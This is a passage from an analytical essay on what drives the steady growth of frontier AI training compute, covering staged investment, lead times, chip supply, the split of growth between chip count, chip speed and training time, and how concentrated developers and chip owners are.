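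The number of models with at least a tenth of the record's compute is more informative, because a company that trained one could plausibly take over from a leader that held back. Epoch AI found a historical median of three such models a year, so by this measure there have usually been only a few candidates. The count has grown by about 11 per cent a year since 2010, though Epoch AI calls that trend weak.

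A developer can also compete on quality without matching the leaders' compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, credit the past decade's scaling to "a few companies" but argue that developers with small budgets will eventually approach the leaders' performance. In their model, all developers get better chips and algorithms, while each further increase in compute improves a model less. The performance gap between a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year and one with a fixed budget therefore widens for some years and then narrows. Their data on training were inconclusive, but two days after Grok 4 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The number of companies with competitive models is thus a poor guide to how many would pay for the next record run.

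### The comparison with Moore's law

People who expect many contributors to keep the compute trend steady usually have Moore's law in mind. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces the rise in transistors per chip to many separate improvements of four kinds: larger chips, finer lines, cleverer circuit design, and new materials and production methods. Moore estimated in 1975 that larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a little over two-thirds of the increase up to then.

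But the people making those improvements were not working independently. An industry group, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, coordinated the advances needed to keep Moore's law going, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Mollick describes how firms came to plan production around the expected rate of progress, which made the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore likewise said that his law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

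The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted by Mollick, complained that economists and sociologists treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory and hardly studied its causes. According to a review in Books & Culture, his book *Knowing Machines* argued that the laser gyroscope came to dominate aircraft navigation largely because of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Expectations could have worked similarly for chips. A maker of production equipment that expects its customers to need finer lines in two years has good reason to be ready by then, and its customers can plan on that. Progress is then steady because everyone is aiming at the same target. Training compute has no official roadmap, but developers can all see the same trend and the size of their rivals' models.

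Moore's law also looks smoother than it was because of how people graphed it. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that he had trouble finding products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without that context, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick points out that a graph with the missing chips would have looked much less regular. The running top ten has a similar bias because it drops developers that fall behind.

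Chip progress also did not always depend on many manufacturers. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then announced it would not develop the next generation of chips, which left three. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* attributes this drop mainly to rising costs. Including process development, the cost of a leading-edge factory grew by about 13 per cent a year while the chip market grew by only 5 per cent, so the remaining firms had to take over the sales of those that left.

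Progress slowed over roughly the same period. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year at the peak of Moore's law, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Physical limits were already making each improvement harder and more expensive, so the loss of manufacturers was probably another result of these pressures rather than the cause of the slowdown.

This pressure is building much faster for frontier AI developers, whose training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that AI revenue was growing about as fast as investment in the largest training runs. If revenue falls behind, the number of companies able to replace a leading developer could shrink much faster than the number of chipmakers did.

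## The view that a few firms respond to the same conditions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have scaled up their largest models at broadly similar rates, and three companies are too few for their differences to cancel out. A third view attributes this similarity to the companies' circumstances. On this view, a handful of firms decide how much compute goes into frontier models, but rivals, revenue, expected returns and the supply of chips and power leave each firm little room to decide differently. Similarly, the owners of petrol stations on the same road set their own prices, but those prices move together because the owners buy from the same refineries and can see one another's signs.

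Like the other two views, this one is a reconstruction. Epoch AI's researchers come closest to stating it, though they were asking how long compute could keep growing, not why it had grown so regularly.

### Why firms scale up in stages

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would soon slow, partly because investors don't know how much additional compute will earn. The economic model GATE implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

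Epoch AI expects firms to scale up by about a factor of ten at a time. A firm buys the compute, releases products built with it, sees what they earn and decides whether to continue. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost about $10 trillion at the same prices. A company scaling up in tenfold steps would spend about $100 billion on the first, or 1 per cent of the full amount, and could stop there if the returns were poor.

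Even very few firms could produce regular growth if they expand in stages. If they all wait for the same kind of evidence before each expansion, and that evidence takes about the same time to reach each firm, they will expand at a similar pace.

### How long each stage takes

Lead time is the delay between deciding on an investment and being able to use what it buys. Epoch AI estimates that larger investments have longer lead times, because they need things that nobody has built yet.

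| What the firm needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

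Within days, cloud companies can supply a thousand chips, enough for a training run of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. But Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, largely because ASML, which makes most of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it.

Epoch AI sums this up as about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. But going from $3 billion to $30 billion adds at most a year, while going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds at least two. The rule therefore depends heavily on whether firms will need factories that do not yet exist.

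Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030. Allowing for lead times delays this by five years, to about 2035. A rough calculation shows where the delay comes from. Three 2.2-fold increases multiply to about a tenfold increase, so under the rule each 2.2-fold increase takes four months longer than the one before. The first takes a year and four months, and the second a year and eight months. Five increases bring $15 billion to about $770 billion, and they take ten years instead of five.

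The delay could be much shorter. Epoch AI also gives eight months per tenfold increase as its estimate and calls four months plausible. The same calculation would then give delays of about 3.4 and 1.7 years. The model describes a developer's whole compute stock, and Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that stock.

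Compute spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the figure for 2025. If spending had grown to only 2.2 times its 2025 level, it would have been about $37 billion.

Lenders have not always waited to see returns either. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. For the largest loan, $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips, the lenders committed to the whole sum in advance. They release it in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, so that they always have hardware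 to seize if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, reassured them by promising to cover part of any loss. So building in stages doesn't necessarily mean that firms pause between stages to judge the results.

Long lead times can also steady the trend. The compute that comes online this year reflects decisions from the past two or three years, so a change in plans takes time to affect it. Moody's estimated that in mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The companies chose to sign those leases, but now have less freedom to cut back because of them.

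### Competition and the risk of building too little

On a 2024 earnings call for Alphabet, Google's parent company, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", Sherwood News reported. The same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that companies might be spending billions more than they had to, according to NBC DFW.

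A textbook rule for ordering stock shows how this reasoning could lead rivals to similar decisions. If each unit of missing capacity costs a firm *U* and each unit of idle capacity costs it *O*, the firm should build until the probability that it will have enough capacity reaches *U* ÷ (*U* + *O*). If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, the firm should build until it has an 80 per cent chance of having enough. Competition raises *U* for every firm, because customers who can't get service from one can go to another. Firms with similar forecasts and costs should then expand by similar amounts, even if each suspects that the industry is building too much.

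The costs differ between firms, however. Alphabet, unlike Anthropic, has a large advertising business to absorb a mistake. In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute if human-level AI was imminent. Amodei answered that revenue had been growing tenfold a year and that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve, according to Fortune (2026). Two more years at that rate would take revenue from about $10 billion to $1 trillion. If he bought $1 trillion of compute a year expecting that growth, and revenue grew only fivefold a year, Anthropic would have about $250 billion to pay for it, and he said that even $800 billion would leave it bankrupt.

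A frontier developer therefore loses customers and researchers to its rivals if it buys too little compute, and may not survive if it buys too much. How much choice this leaves depends on the firm. Pichai worried mainly about building too little and Amodei about building too much, so a fall in expected revenue would probably affect Anthropic's plans sooner than Alphabet's.

### The limit set by world production

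Frontier developers also cannot grow faster than the chip industry indefinitely. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power use, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

OpenAI was therefore taking a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent and both quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. After *t* years their share is

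20% × (4/3)^*t*

If the two companies' share grows by a third each year, it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches a little over 80 per cent, about 4.2 times its starting level, in five. Seven months later they would need every AI chip in the world, so their growth would have to slow well before then unless world production sped up.

How long the two companies can keep outgrowing the world total depends on the gap between the growth rates. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued and the two companies kept quadrupling their own capacity each year, their share of the total would double in about 19 months and reach 80 per cent in a little over three years.

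Once the two companies' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If the total triples each year, their compute would grow about 240-fold in five years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it kept quadrupling. For fourfold growth to continue, the world's AI capital expenditure would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. The research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure at nine large cloud companies to rise 106 per cent in 2026 but only 60 per cent in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

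Other customers have reserved many of the remaining chips under long contracts, but the two companies can buy those customers out. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal let Anthropic expand without waiting for a new data centre, but it didn't increase the world's total compute.

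While AI chips are scarce, another company will probably take any that one developer gives up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. According to Key4biz, customers have already booked almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. After such a transfer, world compute would keep growing at the pace set by suppliers, but the largest training run might still shrink if the new owner used the chips to serve customers.

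### How much choice is left

Someone who thinks that individual firms set the trend can accept nearly all of this and still object that firms decide at each stage whether to continue. Lead times affect how soon a firm can build its next cluster, but they don't oblige it to build one. Its leaders have to judge whether the returns justify another tenfold increase, and they can take disappointing revenue as a reason either to stop or to try again with a larger model. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a determined government or company could shorten lead times by spending heavily at the start.

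The best-known example is Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, having decided that buying its own compute would be faster than working with Oracle. Yet it had little lasting effect on the size of the largest data centre. According to Epoch AI, that size has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the record has passed between sites owned by xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. When Colossus opened, it was only a quarter larger than the biggest Google site. Without it, on Epoch AI's figures, the record would have stayed at 80,000 H100-equivalents until March 2025, when a Microsoft site reached 150,000. Three months later, an Amazon site built for Anthropic passed both with 300,000.

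This comparison assumes that xAI's speed didn't make its rivals hurry. It also covers data centres rather than training runs. xAI used its Colossus data centre to train Grok 3, which raised the record for training compute sevenfold. Other companies had sites as large as Colossus on the way but did not publicly commit them to a run as large as Grok 3's, so Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had much more influence on the largest training run than on the largest data centre.

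The other difficulty is that a shared belief can look like an outside constraint. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four physical limits on training: power, chip production, data and communication delays between chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is roughly the size that growth of four times a year would produce. If projected chip production were the only limit, a run more than four times larger would have been possible. Companies would attempt such a run only if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI attributed the growth in spending up to then to a "scaling-focused view", which developers had adopted because larger models kept performing better.

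If a shared belief in scaling drives the trend, the trend is less secure than one driven by physical supply. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a disappointing result can change opinions at several companies within weeks. Growth would look regular until the belief weakened, and then several firms might cut back at the same time.

### Whether firms in the same position choose alike

Comparing firms that face the same conditions can separate this view from the first. Developers with similar revenue, funding and access to chips should expand at similar rates if conditions set the pace, but often at very different rates if their leaders do. The rates were very different in 2020, when Google trained nothing close to GPT-3 despite having more money and chips than OpenAI. Language models then brought in little revenue to guide either company's decisions, so this view probably fits the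 years since ChatGPT better than the years before it.

Recent hyperscaler spending is mixed evidence for this view. Capex more than doubled in a year at Alphabet and rose 90 per cent at Amazon, but it grew more than threefold at Oracle, according to GlobalData figures in IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). Oracle started from a smaller base, and its growth partly reflects OpenAI's plans because it owns sites built for OpenAI.

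OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer match, since they sell similar products and rent most of their chips. Their leaders seemed to disagree about risk. The Decoder reported that Amodei had suggested OpenAI didn't really understand the risks it was taking, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's discipline with OpenAI's "ferocious" spending. But seven months later, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

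Revenue explains this better than the leaders' attitudes do. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. Anthropic's compute spending then rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. It still grew much more slowly than revenue, perhaps because compute was hard to obtain, though Amodei's caution would have had the same effect.

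## How much of the growth comes from spending and how much from better chips

A firm can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. More chips cost more money, faster chips depend on the companies that design and make them, and longer runs tie up hardware the developer already has. If most of the growth in training compute came from faster chips, the decisions of OpenAI or Google would matter much less than if most of it came from higher spending.

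### Splitting a growth rate

The growth rates of these factors multiply, and it takes logarithms to turn them into shares that add up to a whole. Shipments of Google's TPU chips give a simple example. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore 2 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.21 times, as powerful. In base-10 logarithms,

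log 1.65 + log 1.21 ≈ 0.217 + 0.084 = 0.301 ≈ log 2

Using more chips accounts for 72 per cent of the growth (0.217 ÷ 0.301), and more powerful chips account for the other 28 per cent.

Epoch AI applied this method to 63 frontier models released since 2018, leaving out models fine-tuned from earlier ones. It fitted separate lines to the peak speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the training run.

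| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.149 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.228 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.185 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.6× | | 0.562 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | 0.620 | |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

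The product of the three growth rates, 3.6, falls short of the measured 4.17-fold annual growth because developers disclose different things. One may name its chips but not say how long it used them, and another may do the reverse, so each rate is estimated from a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures, Epoch AI found that the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Better utilisation could be a fourth factor. It seems to have improved about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. An improvement of that size would raise 3.6 to about 4.0, but the three factors already account for the measured growth in the models with complete data.

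The shares change little with which AI models are included. The largest difference comes from limiting the analysis to the top five by training compute, where the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth, compared with 40 per cent in the matching estimate for the top ten. This fits the idea that the very largest runs depend more on buying chips, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

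*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracked 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to performance growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year when each system is measured in its fastest number format. Combined with training runs that lengthen 1.4-fold a year, this gives 4.2-fold annual growth, the same as that of frontier training compute. The match may be partly luck, since the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

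### Freezing one factor at a time

Epoch AI's estimates also let readers calculate how fast training compute would have grown if one factor had stayed constant and the others had grown as they did.

| What stays constant | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6× | about 640× |
| Speed per chip | 2.6× | about 115× |
| Training time | 2.4× | about 77× |
| Number of chips | 2.2× | about 47× |
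| Number of chips and training time | 1.4× | about 6× |

If developers used no more chips and trained for no longer, training compute would double every two years. This is the pace of Moore's law and, according to OpenAI, roughly the pace at which training compute grew before 2012. Almost all of the extra growth in the modern trend therefore comes from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

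This is good evidence that the trend depends on developers' choices, but not that it depends on any one developer's. The calculation holds the number of chips constant at every frontier developer. If only one of them stopped adding chips, its rivals could keep training larger models.

The calculation also assumes that the factors don't affect one another. A developer that couldn't get more chips might train for longer, which would keep growth above 2.2 times a year. But if customers stopped buying more chips each year, chip designers would have less money and less reason to develop faster ones.

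Each generation of chips costs more than the last, so buying the same number of chips takes a bigger budget. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices account for about a third of that gain in performance. Pilz and colleagues found a similar trend in supercomputers, where hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so the cost per chip rose by about a fifth each year.

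If a third of the growth in chip speed also counts as spending, a little over four-fifths of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, using them for longer or paying more for each, and the rest came from cheaper computation. That spending share is slightly above the three-fifths to four-fifths implied by the growth of training costs. The pattern is similar for OpenAI's whole stock of chips, where, on Epoch AI's figures, extra power capacity accounts for 79 per cent of the growth in computing power.

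A developer can lengthen a training run without spending money on new chips, but it gives up whatever else its chips could have done in that time. Developers seem to have had enough capacity to do this. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. They rated each system at its fastest number format, so the margin for runs in 16-bit arithmetic was probably closer to five times. Even so, hardware capacity alone did not determine the size of the largest run.

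### The limit on training time

Training time can't keep growing 1.5-fold a year, because a run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a model by a certain date. If it buys its chips and starts *L* years before that date, the computation it gets for its money is proportional to

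*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the rate at which chips improve per dollar (the natural logarithm of their yearly growth factor). A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but the developer has to buy them earlier, when they are worse. The two effects balance when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. With *g* at 0.281, the estimate for chips in 2022, the best length is about 3.6 years.

Including the rate of algorithmic improvement, 0.541, lowers this limit to 1.2 years, because a developer has to settle most of its methods before the run begins. Rising budgets are another reason to wait, and they reduce the limit to 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips during a run, or 10.2 months if it can.

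Epoch AI later updated the inputs. It estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. The limit is then

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the limit in May 2027. The 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. The formula fits some developers better than others. A developer that rents its chips, for example, has reason to use many of them briefly, just before its deadline, if a cloud company has enough to spare.

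Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year and estimates that training runs will reach it in March 2029. It gives two intervals for that date, one from February 2028 to November 2030 and the other from 2026 to 2036. March 2029 is also later than the previous estimate would suggest, since runs that last 8.6 months in May 2027 would grow to a year by about May 2028. The exact year is uncertain, but these estimates suggest that, on current trends, longer runs will stop contributing to growth before the end of the decade.

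If nothing replaced them, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year (90% interval: 2.3 to 4.3). The central estimate is below the four- to six-fold range that has held so far. The trend could therefore end without any firm reducing its purchases, because all of them had reached the same limit.

If training runs stopped getting longer, developers could compensate by adding chips faster. On Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold, and the total computing power working on the largest run would then grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a seven-month doubling time for the capacity of the largest data centre, or 3.3-fold growth a year, which is not quite enough. A developer could make up the difference by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5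 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers this possible switch from longer runs to more hardware the main reason training might need more power than past trends suggest.

After such a switch, the number of chips would account for nearly three-quarters of the growth instead of two-fifths. The trend would therefore depend more on how much firms choose to spend, even though no firm chose the limit that would cause the switch.

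### Who makes chips faster

Of the three factors, chip speed looks most like Moore's law. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the gains to rising transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI. Memory makers, equipment suppliers, and chip designers all contribute.

One of these sources of improvement, using fewer bits for each number, is running out. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, most of the easy gains from this were gone by 2025.

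A few companies decide which chip improvements reach the market, when, and at what price. Nvidia's chips provided over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. If an engineer elsewhere finds a way to make chips faster, a frontier developer benefits only once one of these companies sells or installs a chip that uses it.

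The long-run growth in the computing power that an average dollar buys comes from many people's engineering, but Nvidia's release dates affect how fast it grows from year to year. It has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which took 79 per cent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI saw weak signs that growth in new computing capacity was slowing, and suggested that this might be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

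Nvidia also decides, by setting its profit margin, how much of the gain from better chips its customers keep. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that difference is Nvidia's margin, since Google pays close to production cost for its own chips.

Chip speed grows too slowly for a delay in new chips to hold back frontier training compute for long. If every designer released its next generation a year late, while developers kept adding chips and lengthening runs as before, the largest models would use about 29 per cent less compute. With training compute growing 4.17-fold a year, that is a delay of about three months. A delay at Nvidia alone would probably matter less, because Google trains its models on its own chips.

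## How many independent decision-makers there are and what that does to stability

A few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, and a few frontier developers train the largest models on them. If these companies planned independently, one company's cutback would often coincide with another's expansion, and total compute would grow more steadily than any single company's. The size of this effect depends on how many companies there are, how unequal their shares of compute are, and how often they expand or cut back together.

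### The developers that use the compute

Epoch AI estimated how many H100-equivalents five frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The figures for a year earlier come mostly from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | December 2025, millions (90% interval) | Share of the five | December 2024, millions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
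| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 28% | 0.39 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 26% | 0.42 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 19% | 0.21 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 16% | 0.25 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 10% | 0.20 | 3.0× |

(The shares add up to 99 because of rounding.)

The sum of the squared shares is about 0.22, so the effective number of actors is 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.5. Five developers of equal size would give 5. The number was 4.6 in December 2024. It doesn't depend much on the uncertain estimates. With DeepMind at the top of its interval and the others at their central values, it would be 4.1.

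The table leaves out some developers. Epoch AI (2026) covered the largest American developers first and has not yet added the Chinese laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad. Even if they had used all of it for frontier AI and divided it among many small developers, the effective number would have risen only to about 6. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute these use.

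The five developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the world's total. Their share depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and the five used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, the total was about 12 million and their share was 51 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language-model developers, running models that anyone can download, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Those users help to steady the growth of the world's compute stock, but they don't train frontier models.

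### The companies that own the chips

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated in a few firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the level is uncertain by a few percentage points.

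Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, which leaves roughly 36 per cent for the other three hyperscalers. Even if those three had equal shares and every other owner were tiny, the effective number of owners would be below nine. The concentration comes partly from the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers account for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips.

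Most of these owners also rent chips to frontier developers:

| Developer | Where its compute comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | mainly Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with newer contracts at Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, with some capacity from Oracle |

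CoreWeave and Nebius are younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Microsoft rents capacity from companies like CoreWeave and then rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

### Why owners and developers don't decide separately

The five largest owners and the five developers are eight companies in total, because Google and Meta are on both lists. Some of their decisions also depend on each other. For example, Anthropic can't use a new data centre unless a cloud company builds it, and the cloud company won't build it unless it expects a tenant.

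A project is less certain when two companies must agree to it. Suppose Anthropic and a cloud company each have a 10 per cent chance of backing out of a planned data centre, independently of each other. Because either can stop the project, it has a 19 per cent chance of failing. If two developers instead plan separate data centres, each with an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that both plans fail is only 1 per cent. Extra developers make growth in total compute steadier because one can expand when another doesn't.

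An owner can often find another tenant, as SpaceX did when it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceXAI had built the site mainly for its own model, Grok, and The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* suggests that Grok alone couldn't justify the cost. Moving the site's about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures lowers the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 4.3.

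Investments and long contracts tie the companies more closely together. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic and Amazon $8 billion. Both therefore had a stake in one of their largest compute customers. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years and Amazon $100 billion over ten. CoinGape's later article on Anthropic's confidential filing, *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute*, gives at least $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon.

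SpaceX depends on a competitor for much of its revenue. One customer provided 34.5 per cent of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, but after the first few months of 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and SpaceX found no other tenant, SpaceX would have less money for its own models. A setback for Anthropic could therefore slow compute growth at two of the five developers.

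### Why large firms don't average out

Economists have studied a similar problem in national economies. If an economy has *N* firms of equal size that grow independently, fluctuations in total output shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. A large firm's growth typically varies by about 12 per cent a year, so with a million equal firms the economy's growth would vary by only 0.012 per cent, far less than the roughly 1 per cent that economists observe. They therefore usually explained booms and recessions by events that affect everyone, such as changes in interest rates or oil prices.

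*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that this argument fails when a few firms are very large. Firm sizes in the United States roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes firms about half as common. Aggregate fluctuations then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/ln *N* as the number of firms, *N*, grows. For a million firms, √*N* is 1,000 but ln *N* is only about 14, so the firms' individual fluctuations cancel out far less.

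A large firm's troubles don't average out across its parts. In Gabaix's example, if Walmart doubles its number of shops, the new shops share the company's management and its mistakes, so its percentage fluctuations stay about the same. Similarly, a developer with a million chips is no steadier than one with half a million if the same few executives control them all.

Gabaix tested the idea on the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance, using data from 1951 to 2008. For each firm, he took the growth in sales per employee, subtracted the group's average, and weighted the difference by the firm's size. The sum of these weighted differences explained about a third of the variation in the growth of output per person.

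The clearest case was in 1970, when a ten-week strike closed much of General Motors. The company's sales, which had equalled about 2.5 per cent of GDP, fell by 31 per cent. Gabaix calculated that this directly cut growth by about half a percentage point in a year when growth was three points below normal. He estimated that knock-on effects tripled the damage. But he called his results provisional, because a shock to a whole industry can hit its largest firm hardest and be mistaken for a problem specific to that firm.

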